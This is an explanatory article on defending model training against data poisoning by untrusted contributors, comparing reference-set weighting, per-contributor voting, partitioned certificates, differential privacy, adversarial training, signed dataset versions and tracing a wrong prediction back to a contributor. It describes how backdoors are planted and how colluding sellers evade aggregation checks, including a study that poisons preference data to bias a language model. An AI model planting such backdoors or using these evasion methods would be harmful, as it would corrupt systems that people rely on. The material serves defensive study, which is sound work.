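A recipient with trusted data doesn't have to assume an honest majority. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, compare each contribution with a reference set and give more weight to those that resemble it. If dᵢ is the distance of dataset i from the reference set, nᵢ its number of records and wᵢ its weight, the method chooses weights that minimise

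Σ wᵢ dᵢ + λ √(Σ wᵢ² / nᵢ).

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The first part favours datasets close to the reference set, while the second discourages relying on only a few. A very large λ gives every record the same weight, as in ordinary merging. As λ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the closest dataset, which would be the reference set itself if the recipient included it in training.

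For datasets of equal size, the best weights are proportional to c − dᵢ, where the cutoff c rises with λ. Any dataset at or beyond the cutoff gets no weight. Suppose c = 0.25, nine of the hospital's datasets are at a distance of 0.05, and one is at 0.15. The distant dataset gets half the weight of each of the others, so it makes up about 5% of the training loss instead of 10%.

The choice of weights comes from a theorem that bounds the final model's error. The bound rises with the datasets' average distance, weighted by wᵢ, and with the second part of the formula. Unlike the 2020 theorem, this one holds whatever share of contributors send bad data. However, it assumes that each contributor's records are drawn at random from some distribution, possibly a bad one, whereas a real attacker can pick each record individually.

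Konstantinov and Lampert first tested the method on classifying reviews of 957 Amazon products as positive or negative. For each product, they used 100 of its own reviews as the reference set and 100 reviews of every other product as contributions. The average error was 28.9% with weighting, 30.1% with the reference reviews alone and 31.2% with all the reviews merged. The contributors were honest but covered different products, so the method can also help when some honest data are less relevant.

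In the second experiment, they divided animal photographs into 60 groups of 500, kept one group as the reference set and corrupted up to 59 of the others. The corruptions included shuffled labels, blurred images and swapped colours. For each number of corrupted groups from one up, they compared the methods on 510 combinations of task and corruption. Weighting was clearly better than merging everything in 115 combinations when ten groups were corrupted, and in 468 when 50 groups were corrupted. When all 59 were corrupted, weighting did about as well as training on the reference set alone.

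Weighting was clearly worse than a rival method in only one of the experiment's roughly 25,600 comparisons. A result counted as clearly worse only if the difference was larger than the two methods' standard deviations combined, so smaller losses may have gone unrecorded.

None of these corruptions came from an attacker trying to stay close to the reference set. In the hospital's example, an insider who adds X99 to 100 records and falsifies the labels raises the dataset's distance from 0.05 to at most 0.10. Even at 0.10, the dataset's share of the training loss would fall only from 10% to about 7.7%, and a logistic regression could still learn the backdoor.

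The specialist clinic, by contrast, would get little or no weight because its distance from an ordinary reference set is at least 0.8, even if it had the only good data on a rare disease. The hospital would also have to set aside some of its 500 checked records for testing, because the method uses the reference set to choose the weights. For a simple model, the extra computation is modest, consisting of ten distances and repeated training to choose λ.

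### One contributor, one vote

The hospital can limit each contributor's influence more directly by training a separate model on each dataset and letting the models vote on every patient. A contributor can then change only one vote per patient, even with 2,000 poisoned records.

Suppose a votes go to the winning label and b to the runner-up. A malicious contributor does most damage by moving a vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the gap by two. The result is therefore safe from k malicious contributors if

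a − b > 2k.

If seven models predict "ill" and three predict "healthy", the gap is four votes. One malicious contributor can't change the result, but two could cause a tie by moving two votes. The hospital can therefore certify this prediction against one malicious contributor. If all ten models agreed, it could certify the prediction against four.

This certificate doesn't depend on how the attack works, so it covers backdoors, false labels and any other change to a contributor's records. But it requires the models to be separate. If the hospital used all the merged records to rescale measurements or to choose which ones to include, one contributor could influence every model.

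*SafeNet* (Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea, 2022) uses this kind of voting for organisations that train a model together without showing one another their data. Each organisation trains a model on its own records, setting aside 10% of them for validation. Servers then use encrypted computation to remove models with low accuracy on the combined validation records and to count the votes of the rest. The certificates also apply to the hospital, because its contributors can submit only data, whereas a malicious organisation in SafeNet can submit any model.

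The hospital could use its own reference set, which attackers can't alter, to filter out weak models. This would mainly remove useless models, since backdoored ones would usually pass.

Voting recovered much of the accuracy gained from having more data. The table compares one contributor's model with the vote. EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, is divided by writer. For the other datasets, the researchers gave contributors moderately different mixtures of classes.

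| Dataset | Contributors | One contributor's model | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20 | 80.05% | 89.48% |
| Adult | 20 | 77.32% | 81.41% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 71.68% | 83.26% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 54.03% | 62.76% |
| EMNIST | 100 | 54.05% | 79.19% |

On CIFAR-10, a model trained on all the data reached 65% accuracy, about two percentage points higher than voting. The contributors started from the same pretrained network and trained only its last layer. The gap might be larger if each contributor had to train a whole network on a small dataset.

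Chaudhari and colleagues then gave an attacker control of one contributor. In the backdoor attack, the attacker added 100 images containing the trigger. In the targeted attacks, the attacker tried to change the model's answers for 100 chosen test images that were either easy or hard to classify.

| Dataset and method | Clean accuracy with a backdoor | Backdoor success | Success on easy images | Success on hard images |
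|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one pooled model | 89.14% | 100% | 83% | 90% |
| MNIST, vote of 20 | 88.68% | 4% | 1% | 10% |
| Fashion-MNIST, one pooled model | 84.07% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, vote of 10 | 84.36% | 0% | 0% | 32% |

Voting almost eliminated the backdoor with little or no loss of accuracy. It protected the hard images less well because the honest contributors' models already gave conflicting predictions for them, and some of those errors would have occurred without an attack. In a simpler test with only the digits 1 and 7, the backdoor's success rate stayed at 0% with up to nine malicious contributors out of 20.

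Certificates are harder to obtain when the models are less accurate. On CIFAR-10, the vote was correct for 62.8% of images. It was both correct and certified against one malicious contributor for 51.9%, and against two for 39.8%. The remaining images weren't necessarily vulnerable to an attack that a contributor could carry out, because the certificate assumes that an attacker can change a vote in whatever way does the most harm.

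Suppose each of the hospital's honest models is wrong for 10% of patients, independently of the others, and every malicious model votes for the wrong label. With one attacker, the vote is wrong or tied for 0.8% of patients. This rises to 3.8% with two attackers, 15% with three and 47% with four. Real models make many of the same mistakes, so the vote would do worse than this on patients who are hard to classify. SafeNet's theorem on overall accuracy also assumes independent errors, but its certificate for an individual prediction doesn't.

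A certified prediction can still be wrong. If only one honest contributor has records of a rare disease, the other nine models may all mistake it for the same common disease. The vote is then nine to one for the wrong diagnosis, which is certified against up to three malicious contributors. A single model trained on the merged data might have learned to recognise the rare disease from that contributor's records.

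Large differences between honest contributors also weaken the vote. When Chaudhari and colleagues gave each contributor an extremely unbalanced mix of Fashion-MNIST's ten classes, the models averaged 17% accuracy on the validation records, and the protection failed. They recommend not using SafeNet in such cases. The hospital could spot this problem early by testing each model on its reference set.

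Training ten small models on a tenth of the data each takes about as much computation as training one on everything, but every prediction requires running all ten. In SafeNet's encrypted system, a prediction took 26 milliseconds instead of 3.5. Contributors' models can share a pretrained network and differ only in their last layers, which reduced the slowdown from about 8 times to 1.62 times in one test. But a backdoor in the shared network could then affect every vote.

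Training each model on several contributors' data could make the models more accurate, but it lets each attacker affect more of the votes. Training one model for every pair of the hospital's ten contributors produces 45 models, and one attacker affects nine of them. Two attackers affect 17, and three affect 24, which is a majority. Even a unanimous vote is therefore safe from only two attackers, compared with four when each model has one contributor. On EMNIST, SafeNet made more predictions that were both correct and certified than an earlier method by Cao and colleagues, which trained models on groups of two or four contributors.

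### Splitting the data by record instead

Other voting methods start from one merged dataset and ignore who sent each record. A fixed rule assigns each record to one of several partitions, and one model is trained on each partition. One poisoned record can then change at most one vote, so the certificate is stated in terms of the number of poisoned records rather than contributors.

If the hospital split its data into 50 partitions of about 400 records, 24 poisoned records could not overturn a unanimous vote. But an insider with 2,000 records could poison every partition, as could five colluders who sent ten poisoned records each. If the hospital split the data by contributor instead, four contributors with 8,000 records between them could not overturn a unanimous vote of ten.

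Splitting by record works better against an attacker who can place only a few records but can spread them across many datasets, for example by corrupting web pages that honest contributors copy. Ten records could affect all ten contributors' models, but at most ten of the 50 partitions. Training one model per contributor also makes less sense when 1,000 contributors supply 20 records each. The recipient could instead assign whole contributors to 50 groups and train a model on each group, so that each contributor still affects only one vote but each model has about 400 records.

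*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses information from inside the models to work out how vulnerable such a vote is to false labels. This may allow a stronger certificate than an ordinary one, which has to assume that one poisoned record is enough to change a model's vote. But the hospital's contributors can also change the patients' measurements, which a guarantee against false labels doesn't cover.

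Partitioned training can also protect language models, according to *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026). The researchers tried to make a model favour a chosen subject by manipulating 10% of a preference dataset, which is used to teach the model what answers people prefer. They compared one model trained on all the data with 20 models that voted on each token. In the less random of two settings, the attack's success rate fell from 35.7% to 1.49% when the subject was Trump, from 24.3% to 1.56% for Starbucks, and from 9.08% to 0% for immigration.

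The certificates alone may not explain these results, because poison making up 10% of the dataset could reach most or all of the partitions. Voting may have helped because the attack changed only a minority of even the single model's answers, and a majority vote tends to remove words that most models wouldn't choose. A backdoor that works almost every time might survive if it reached most of the partitions. The hospital would also have to run 20 language models for every answer.

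### Differential privacy for whole contributors

Differential privacy limits how much any one participant can affect the result of a computation. It normally protects people's data from exposure, but the same limit applies to poisoning. At the contributor level, it treats a whole dataset as one participant. If D and D′ differ only in what one contributor sent, a training or prediction method has this property if, for every possible outcome,

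P(outcome with D) ≤ e^ε · P(outcome with D′).

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. If k contributors collude, replacing their honest datasets one at a time multiplies the probability by at most e^ε each time, and so by at most e^(kε) in total.

With ε = 0.5, one contributor can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, and two colluding contributors can multiply it by at most e¹, or about 2.72. Suppose the model would classify an ill patient with the code X99 as healthy 5% of the time if everyone were honest. Two attackers could raise this to at most 13.6%, whatever records they sent. Five attackers could multiply it by at most 12.2, raising it to no more than 61%.

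SafeNet can provide this guarantee by adding random noise to the vote counts before picking the winner. Changing one contributor's model can lower one count by one and raise another by one, a total change of two, so Chaudhari and colleagues draw the noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 2/ε.

For ε = 0.5, the scale is 4. With ten votes and two possible labels, this noise would reverse a vote of seven to three about 28% of the time and a unanimous vote about 9% of the time. With 1,000 contributors, it would almost never reverse a vote of 700 to 300. Hayes and Ohrimenko similarly say that privacy guarantees for whole parties work well with hundreds or thousands of parties, each with a small part of the data. They developed their own defence for groups of up to about 20.

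The guarantee also covers only one prediction. If the attackers' goal depends on several predictions, the values of ε add up, so ten predictions at ε = 0.5 have a combined ε of 5, even with one attacker. The hospital could instead train a single private model by limiting each contributor's effect on every training step and adding noise to each step. All later predictions would then share one guarantee, but with ten contributors the noise would probably greatly reduce accuracy.

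Limiting how much each contributor can change the model also restricts an honest contributor who has the only examples of a rare disease, because the method can't give an honest dataset more influence without giving a malicious one the same. Adding noise to a vote takes negligible extra computation, but private training has to process each contributor's data separately at every step.

### Removing patterns specific to one contributor

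Hayes and Ohrimenko wanted a defence against their contamination attack that still produced one model from all the data. They first tried simpler checks. Accuracy on each class was too weak a signal when few records were contaminated. Comparisons of the parties' attributes missed an attacker who changed only 1% of their own records. Training on nine parties and testing on the tenth made little difference when 1% to 8% of the training set was contaminated.

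Their defence, called adversarial training, uses two neural networks. The first predicts the label from a patient's record, and the second tries to guess which contributor sent the record, using only the first network's output. The two train together. The second tries to guess correctly, while the first minimises

loss on the labels − c × loss of the contributor-guessing network,

where c controls how strongly the first network tries to hide the contributor. Hayes and Ohrimenko used c = 3. If one bank's records link single men to default and the other banks' records don't, predictions that follow this link help the second network identify the bank. The first network therefore has a reason to ignore the link. The hospital doesn't have to know in advance which contributor is malicious or which attribute they have chosen.

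Hayes and Ohrimenko prove that if the first network predicts as well as possible and its output reveals nothing about the contributor, its predictions don't depend on the contaminated data. But such a network may not exist, and training may not find it if it does, so the proof doesn't guarantee this for the model the hospital gets.

In the experiments, contaminated records made up 10% of the merged training data for Adult and Credit Card and 5% for News20. On all three datasets, adversarial training substantially reduced the share of people or posts with the chosen attribute that received the attacker's label. It also had the highest validation accuracy of the methods compared. On Adult, the defended model was about as resistant to the attack as a model trained only on one honest party's data, whatever the amount of contamination.

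A variant trains the first network to make every contributor look equally likely to have supplied a given record. On the Adult dataset, it reduced the attack's effect even when the attacker controlled seven of the ten parties and spread the contaminated records among them. A majority vote gives no guarantee in that situation. However, these experiments tested only one kind of attack, and the attackers didn't try to get around the defence.

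The defence could be much weaker against a small backdoor. If an insider gives 100 of 2,000 patients the code X99 and a false label, the predictions for most of that dataset stay the same and reveal little about who sent it. Training then does little to stop the first network from using the code. Hayes and Ohrimenko didn't test triggers that were absent from honest data.

In a test of how differences between honest parties affect the results, the Adult data was divided by occupation among nine parties. Adversarial training reduced validation accuracy from 71.5% to 70.9% and the accuracy of guessing the party from 64.2% to 19.3%. Random guesses would be right 11.1% of the time, so the predictions still revealed a little about their source.

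The loss of accuracy would be much greater in the specialist clinic's case. If all its patients are ill but only a fifth of the other contributors' patients are, correct predictions reveal something about where a record came from. To hide the source completely, the model would have to predict illness for the same share of patients in both groups. Its error rates for the two groups would then add up to at least 80%. A smaller c would reduce this loss but would also weaken the defence.

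The second network was nearly the same size as the first in these experiments, so each training step would probably take the hospital up to about twice as much computation. The hospital would also need several training runs to choose c, but it could discard the second network afterwards, so predictions would take no more computation than usual.

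## Contributor identity, fixed dataset versions and tracing

A vote among separately trained models protects the hospital only if different people control the contributors' accounts. Four malicious contributors cannot change the result of a unanimous vote of ten, but one person with five accounts could force a tie. The hospital sees only account names, but the platform can ask who controls them, notice that several accounts log in from the same place, keep every old version of a dataset, and warn everyone who downloaded a bad one.

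### Limits on accounts and organisations

A cap on each account's records works only if extra accounts cost something. If each account costs q, an attacker who needs r poisoned records under a cap of c pays (r/c) × q, with r/c rounded up. For example, placing 1,000 records under a cap of 100 takes ten accounts. If accounts are free, the total is zero however low the cap is, and the attacker only has to make each dataset look convincing. The cap affects honest contributors more, because a cap of 100 would shrink the hospital's training set from 20,000 records to 1,000.

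Free accounts also let an attacker crowd out honest contributors. Suppose the platform has 30 honest datasets about the disease, and the hospital picks ten at random. An attacker who uploads one dataset has a 32% chance of having it picked. An attacker who uploads 30 supplies five of the ten on average, which removes the honest majority that several of the training methods above need.

The platform can deter fake contributors by verifying organisations, since inventing a clinic is much harder than inventing an email address. It might look up a clinic in an official register, have a named person there sign a contract, and apply the cap to the clinic as a whole, however many accounts its staff open. A verified contributor also knows that the platform can ban or sue them.

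But two real clinics can still collude, and under a cap of 2,000 they would together supply a fifth of the hospital's data. One company may own several registered clinics, and an attacker may upload data through a clinic's stolen account. Strict verification may also keep out individuals and small groups with useful data.

### Choosing among sellers who may be colluding

*Benchmarking Robust Aggregation in Gradient Data Marketplaces* (Song, Galhotra and Mehnaz, 2025) tests how well a buyer can avoid malicious sellers by comparing what they send. In its running example, a hospital with a small labelled dataset pays clinics to help improve a diagnostic model, and one operator poses as two of the clinics. The sellers send a new gradient computed on their records every round, and the buyer can't read the records, so the paper's percentages don't carry over to a platform for datasets.

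Three of the ten sellers in the main tests tried to plant a backdoor, each by poisoning half of its records. In every round, a broker used one of several methods to decide which sellers' gradients to accept, and paid those sellers. FLTrust compares each gradient with one computed on the buyer's own data. MartFL looks for a group of sellers whose gradients resemble one another, and Multi-Krum keeps the gradients closest to their neighbours. Of the datasets, CIFAR-100 contains photographs and Texas-100 contains hospital discharge records.

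| Dataset and method | Model accuracy | Backdoor success | Honest sellers accepted | Malicious sellers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, accept everyone | 46.3% | 79.8% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100, FLTrust | 48.4% | 79.8% | 98.6% | 96.1% |
| CIFAR-100, MartFL | 46.9% | 74.9% | 62.5% | 42.3% |
| CIFAR-100, Multi-Krum | 19.1% | 90.7% | 17.7% | 58.6% |
| Texas-100, accept everyone | 61.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
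| Texas-100, FLTrust | 47.2% | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Texas-100, MartFL | 60.6% | 100% | 52.5% | 57.2% |
| Texas-100, Multi-Krum | 49.5% | 0.4% | 42.9% | 0% |

Comparison with the buyer's own data gave almost no protection because the malicious sellers trained on enough ordinary records for their gradients to look normal. On the discharge records, MartFL accepted malicious sellers slightly more often than honest ones, whose patients differed more from clinic to clinic.

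Song and colleagues report that with ten sellers, no setting they tried on CIFAR-100 both limited the acceptance rate of malicious sellers to 20% and kept accuracy at 40% or more. With 100 sellers, MartFL accepted 12% of the malicious ones at an accuracy of 44.5%, but the backdoor still worked 33% of the time. Results also differed between datasets. On the discharge records, Multi-Krum stopped the backdoor but rejected more than half of the honest sellers and lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points. On handwritten characters, it cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 5.3% and lowered accuracy by only one point.

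MartFL selected sellers less reliably when the malicious ones coordinated. When they estimated the average honest gradient and clustered around it, MartFL accepted 80% of them on CIFAR-100, rising to 98% when they knew the exact average. A lone malicious seller was eventually accepted about 60% of the time, but needed roughly 11 to 20 rounds of feedback to learn how, and a contributor who uploads once gets no such feedback.

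A larger reference set didn't help. FLTrust still accepted at least 98% of malicious sellers when the buyer's own data equalled 5%, 10% or 20% of the training data. The hospital's 500 records equal only 2.5% of its 20,000. A reference set with a very skewed mix of classes did far more damage, and the model did no better than random guessing in seven of ten runs. The hospital should therefore make sure its 500 patients are typical of those it treats.

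Rejecting honest sellers can also drive them away. In a simulation of repeated sales with MartFL, honest sellers left after a set number of unpaid rounds in a row. With a limit of two rounds, only malicious sellers remained by the end. With a limit of five, 39% of the remaining sellers were malicious.

Methods that compare whole datasets, such as the reference-set weighting of Konstantinov and Lampert, probably share some of these weaknesses.

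Song and colleagues propose deposits as an alternative but haven't tested them. Each seller would put down money in proportion to the size of its dataset and lose it if an audit found manipulation. An attacker couldn't reduce the total deposit by splitting poisoned records across accounts. In the earlier smoking example, five accounts with 10,000 records between them would need five times the deposit of one account with 2,000. But if the deposit were $1 per record and audits caught 10% of attacks, the attacker would expect to lose only $1,000. Deposits could also exclude sellers with little money.

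### Proving which data the recipient trained on

Identity checks establish who owns an account. Hashes and signatures tie that owner to an exact file, in five steps:

1. The contributor computes the file's cryptographic hash, a short string that depends on every character in the file. Changing one patient's label produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash under a modern hash function.
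2. The contributor signs the hash, the dataset's name and the version number with a private key that only they hold.
3. The platform publishes the matching public key beside the contributor's verified identity. It also enters the signed hash in a log that it can extend but not rewrite.
4. The hospital downloads the file, computes the hash itself, compares it with the signed one, and uses the public key to check the signature. It discards the file if either check fails.
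5. The hospital records the version and hash of each dataset, keeps the files, and uses the same ones whenever it retrains.

A hash alone would reveal a damaged download, but a dishonest platform employee could replace both the file and the hash published beside it. The signature prevents this because the employee doesn't have the contributor's key. Signing the version number stops anyone from passing off an old file as the latest one.

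The platform can make changes to the log detectable by linking its entries. If H is the hash function, it computes

eₜ = H(eₜ₋₁, entry t),

so each value depends on every earlier entry. Anyone who has kept a recent value can tell if the platform later alters the past. A dishonest operator could still show different logs to different users, unless those users compare their values.

The hospital has so far assumed that the operator delivers exactly what contributors uploaded. If contributors sign their uploads, the hospital mainly has to trust that each public key belongs to the clinic named as its owner.

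Official guidance recommends most of these steps. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It advises organisations to sign original datasets and to have anyone who changes them sign the revised version. It also suggests using trusted certificate authorities, which confirm who owns a public key. CISA's announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), addresses the guidance to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, but a dataset platform could follow much of it.

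Some platforms already make fixed versions easy to use. Hugging Face, a large host of models and datasets, keeps datasets in Git repositories, where a hash identifies each version. Its download tools let a recipient use the hash to request an exact version instead of the latest one.

These measures do not stop a contributor from submitting poisoned data. An insider who adds the code X99 can sign the file with their own key, and the file will pass every check. In the terms of the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, signatures make it harder for an outsider to gain control over training data, but the contributor still has that control. Someone who steals a clinic's key can also sign in its name.

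For datasets that consist of web addresses, the NSA recommends that the compiler attach a hash to every item and that recipients discard anything that doesn't match. This protects recipients if someone buys an expired domain and replaces an image after the compiler has hashed it. It doesn't help if the image was already poisoned, and recipients will also lose harmless images that a website has resized.

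For data crawled from the open web, which no compiler vouches for, the guidance suggests accepting an image and caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This check has the same weakness as a limit on free accounts, because an attacker can set up many websites if websites are cheap.

Staying with a fixed version also means missing corrections. Before accepting an update, the hospital can compare the two versions and check only the differences. If a contributor changes 100 of 2,000 records, a doctor who spends two minutes on each can read the changes in 3 hours 20 minutes, compared with about 67 hours for the full dataset.

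### Records of where data came from

A provenance record lists where data came from and what happened to it. In Data Station, a system by Xia and colleagues, users send their computations to the data, and the platform keeps a tamper-proof log of every task and every attempt to access data. The log can cover training because training takes place on the platform.

On a download platform, the operator's log ends when the hospital receives the file, so the hospital has to keep its own log from then on. It should log each record's contributor, dataset version and any cleaning, but keep the contributor's name out of the model's inputs. The NSA advises storing every lasting change as a new entry and verifying the database before each training run. If that check fails, the organisation should abort the run and audit the whole database.

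Provenance is especially useful when an honest contributor has copied poisoned material. If the contributor lists the web page and date for each record, the hospital can find other datasets that used the same page. But contributors write these descriptions themselves, and a signed description can still be false. The NSA also suggests requiring providers to certify that their data contain no known compromised material, but this doesn't cover undiscovered poison.

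The NSA's recommendation to add clean data so that the model "forgets" a small number of poisoned examples is less convincing. Clean data can dilute an attack on an ordinary attribute such as smoking, but not a backdoor whose trigger appears in no honest record. The NSA also says that abrupt changes in performance are more likely than gradual ones to indicate an attack, but a backdoor may cause no visible change until someone uses the trigger.

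### Tracing a wrong prediction to a contributor

If a doctor discovers that the model classified an ill patient as healthy, the hospital can look for the data that caused the error, provided it knows which contributor supplied each record. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method for doing this from a single wrong prediction. The method was designed for a service whose servers train on several owners' data without seeing it, but the calculation also works on data that the hospital has downloaded.

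The method compares gradients. Let ẑ be the patient together with the wrong label the model gave, and let z be a training record. If their gradients point in the same direction, training on z also pushes the model towards the wrong answer. The hospital saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training and computes

I(z, ẑ) = Σₜ ηₜ · cos(gₜ(z), gₜ(ẑ)),

where gₜ is the gradient at checkpoint t and ηₜ is the learning rate. The cosine is 1 if two gradients point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It ignores their size, which matters because a model that has learned a backdoor fits the poisoned records well, so their gradients are small.

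A contributor's score is the average of their k highest record scores. Averaging over all the records would hide a small amount of poison. If 100 of an insider's 2,000 records scored 0.9 and the rest scored 0, the overall average would be 0.045, but the average of the top 32 would be 0.9.

Suppose a logistic regression has two inputs: a measurement, which is positive for patients who seem ill and negative for those who seem healthy, and whether the record contains the code X99. The model wrongly classifies a patient as healthy who has the code and a measurement of 3. A poisoned record with the same inputs and a false "healthy" label has a cosine of 1. A correctly labelled record of an ill patient with a measurement of 3 and no code has a cosine of −0.95. However, a correctly labelled record of a healthy patient with a measurement of 2 and no code has a cosine of 0.95, because training on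 it also makes the model more likely to classify patients with positive measurements as healthy. A clinic that contributes several such records could look almost as suspicious as the attacker.

Rose and colleagues tested UTrace with ten data owners, one to four of them malicious. For each attack, they split a fixed number of poisoned records among the malicious owners. They compared UTrace with approximate unlearning, which adjusts the model to forget one owner's data and checks whether the wrong prediction changes. The table gives the share of malicious owners that each method accused on CIFAR-10. They set the thresholds to accuse about 0.1% of honest owners when a clean model made an ordinary mistake. The four numbers in each cell are for one, two, three and four malicious owners.

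| Attack | Poisoned share of all data | UTrace | Approximate unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with false labels | 5% | 100 / 99 / 99 / 95% | 100 / 100 / 100 / 100% |
| False labels for one group of similar images | 2% | 72 / 63 / 47 / 24% | 92 / 55 / 20 / 2% |
| Attack on one chosen image, correct labels | 1% | 50 / 19 / 1 / 0% | 25 / 8 / 1 / 0% |
| Backdoor with correct labels | 1% | 35 / 26 / 16 / 0% | 79 / 47 / 23 / 9% |

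UTrace identified nearly all the owners who planted the ordinary backdoor. Unlearning identified all of them but also wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of honest owners. Both methods did much worse against correctly labelled poison, especially when several owners contributed it. When eight of 20 owners were malicious, however, UTrace identified only 43% of those who planted the ordinary backdoor.

In the test with data most like the hospital's table of measurements, a model detected malware from numerical features of computer files. The attacker set a fixed pattern in a few randomly chosen features, much like adding X99. UTrace flagged the malicious owner 33% of the time when there was one, but flagged only 2% of malicious owners when there were four.

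The rankings were more reliable than the accusations. In the attack on one chosen image, the highest-ranked owner was malicious in every trial. This was true even with four malicious owners, when the threshold produced no accusations. The hospital can therefore use the ranking to decide whom to investigate first, without treating a high rank as proof.

The best k depends on the attack. For the ordinary backdoor with four malicious owners, raising k from 32 to 64 reduced the share of them accused from nearly all to less than 40%, while the attack on a group of images was easiest to trace with k = 256. The hospital wouldn't know which attack it faced, so it should try several values. Rose and colleagues also warn that an attacker might design poison whose gradients don't resemble the gradient of the wrong prediction.

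To score 20,000 records at 50 checkpoints, the hospital would compute a million gradients, which takes little time for a logistic regression. For larger networks, Rose and colleagues use only the last layer or two and compress each gradient, to 64 numbers on CIFAR-10. At four bytes per number, the hospital would need about 256 megabytes to store a million gradients of that size.

### Removing a suspect without blaming the wrong clinic

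The hospital can test its suspicion by removing the highest-ranked dataset, retraining from scratch and running the new model on the same patient's data. If the error remains, it should also remove the next-ranked dataset and try again. This takes at most ten rounds of retraining, while testing every combination of datasets would take about a thousand. The hospital should repeat each test with several random seeds, because a borderline prediction can change by chance.

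Removing datasets one at a time would fail to identify colluders. Suppose five contributors each supply 200 poisoned records, and the backdoor needs 250. Removing any one dataset leaves 800, so the backdoor still works and every contributor appears innocent. Rose and colleagues prove more generally that if some model fits both the honest and the poisoned data as well as possible, the best-fitting models are the same for any mixture that contains some of each.

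If the hospital removes the five datasets one after another, the error disappears after the fourth. The fifth contributor's 200 poisoned records stay in the training set, where they could cause the error again if a new partner added 50 more. The hospital therefore can't clear the remaining contributors just because the error has disappeared.

Rose and colleagues warn that false accusations could have legal consequences for innocent owners. Even at a 0.1% error rate, if the hospital traced 1,000 ordinary errors among ten honest contributors, it would expect to make about ten false accusations. The risk may be higher for specialist clinics than in these experiments, where all the owners had nearly the same mix of classes. A clinic that supplied most of the records resembling a misdiagnosed patient could rank first just because the model learned about such patients mainly from its data.

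The tracing method assumes that error reports are honest, but a malicious user could choose or invent cases that point to a particular clinic. The hospital should therefore confirm the patient's true diagnosis before starting the trace.

The hospital can then have a doctor read the suspect's highest-scoring records, which would take about an hour for 32 records. Ill patients labelled "healthy" whose records contain the code X99 would be strong evidence of poisoning, while healthy patients with worrying measurements would suggest an ordinary mistake. Rose and colleagues' system doesn't allow this check, because its servers keep individual records and their scores private.

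Even clear evidence of poison doesn't prove that the clinic planted it. Someone may have stolen its key, or the clinic may have copied the records from a poisoned source. The hospital can drop the dataset without settling that question, but the platform should ask the clinic for an explanation before banning it. In the meantime, the operator can use its download log to warn other recipients about that version.
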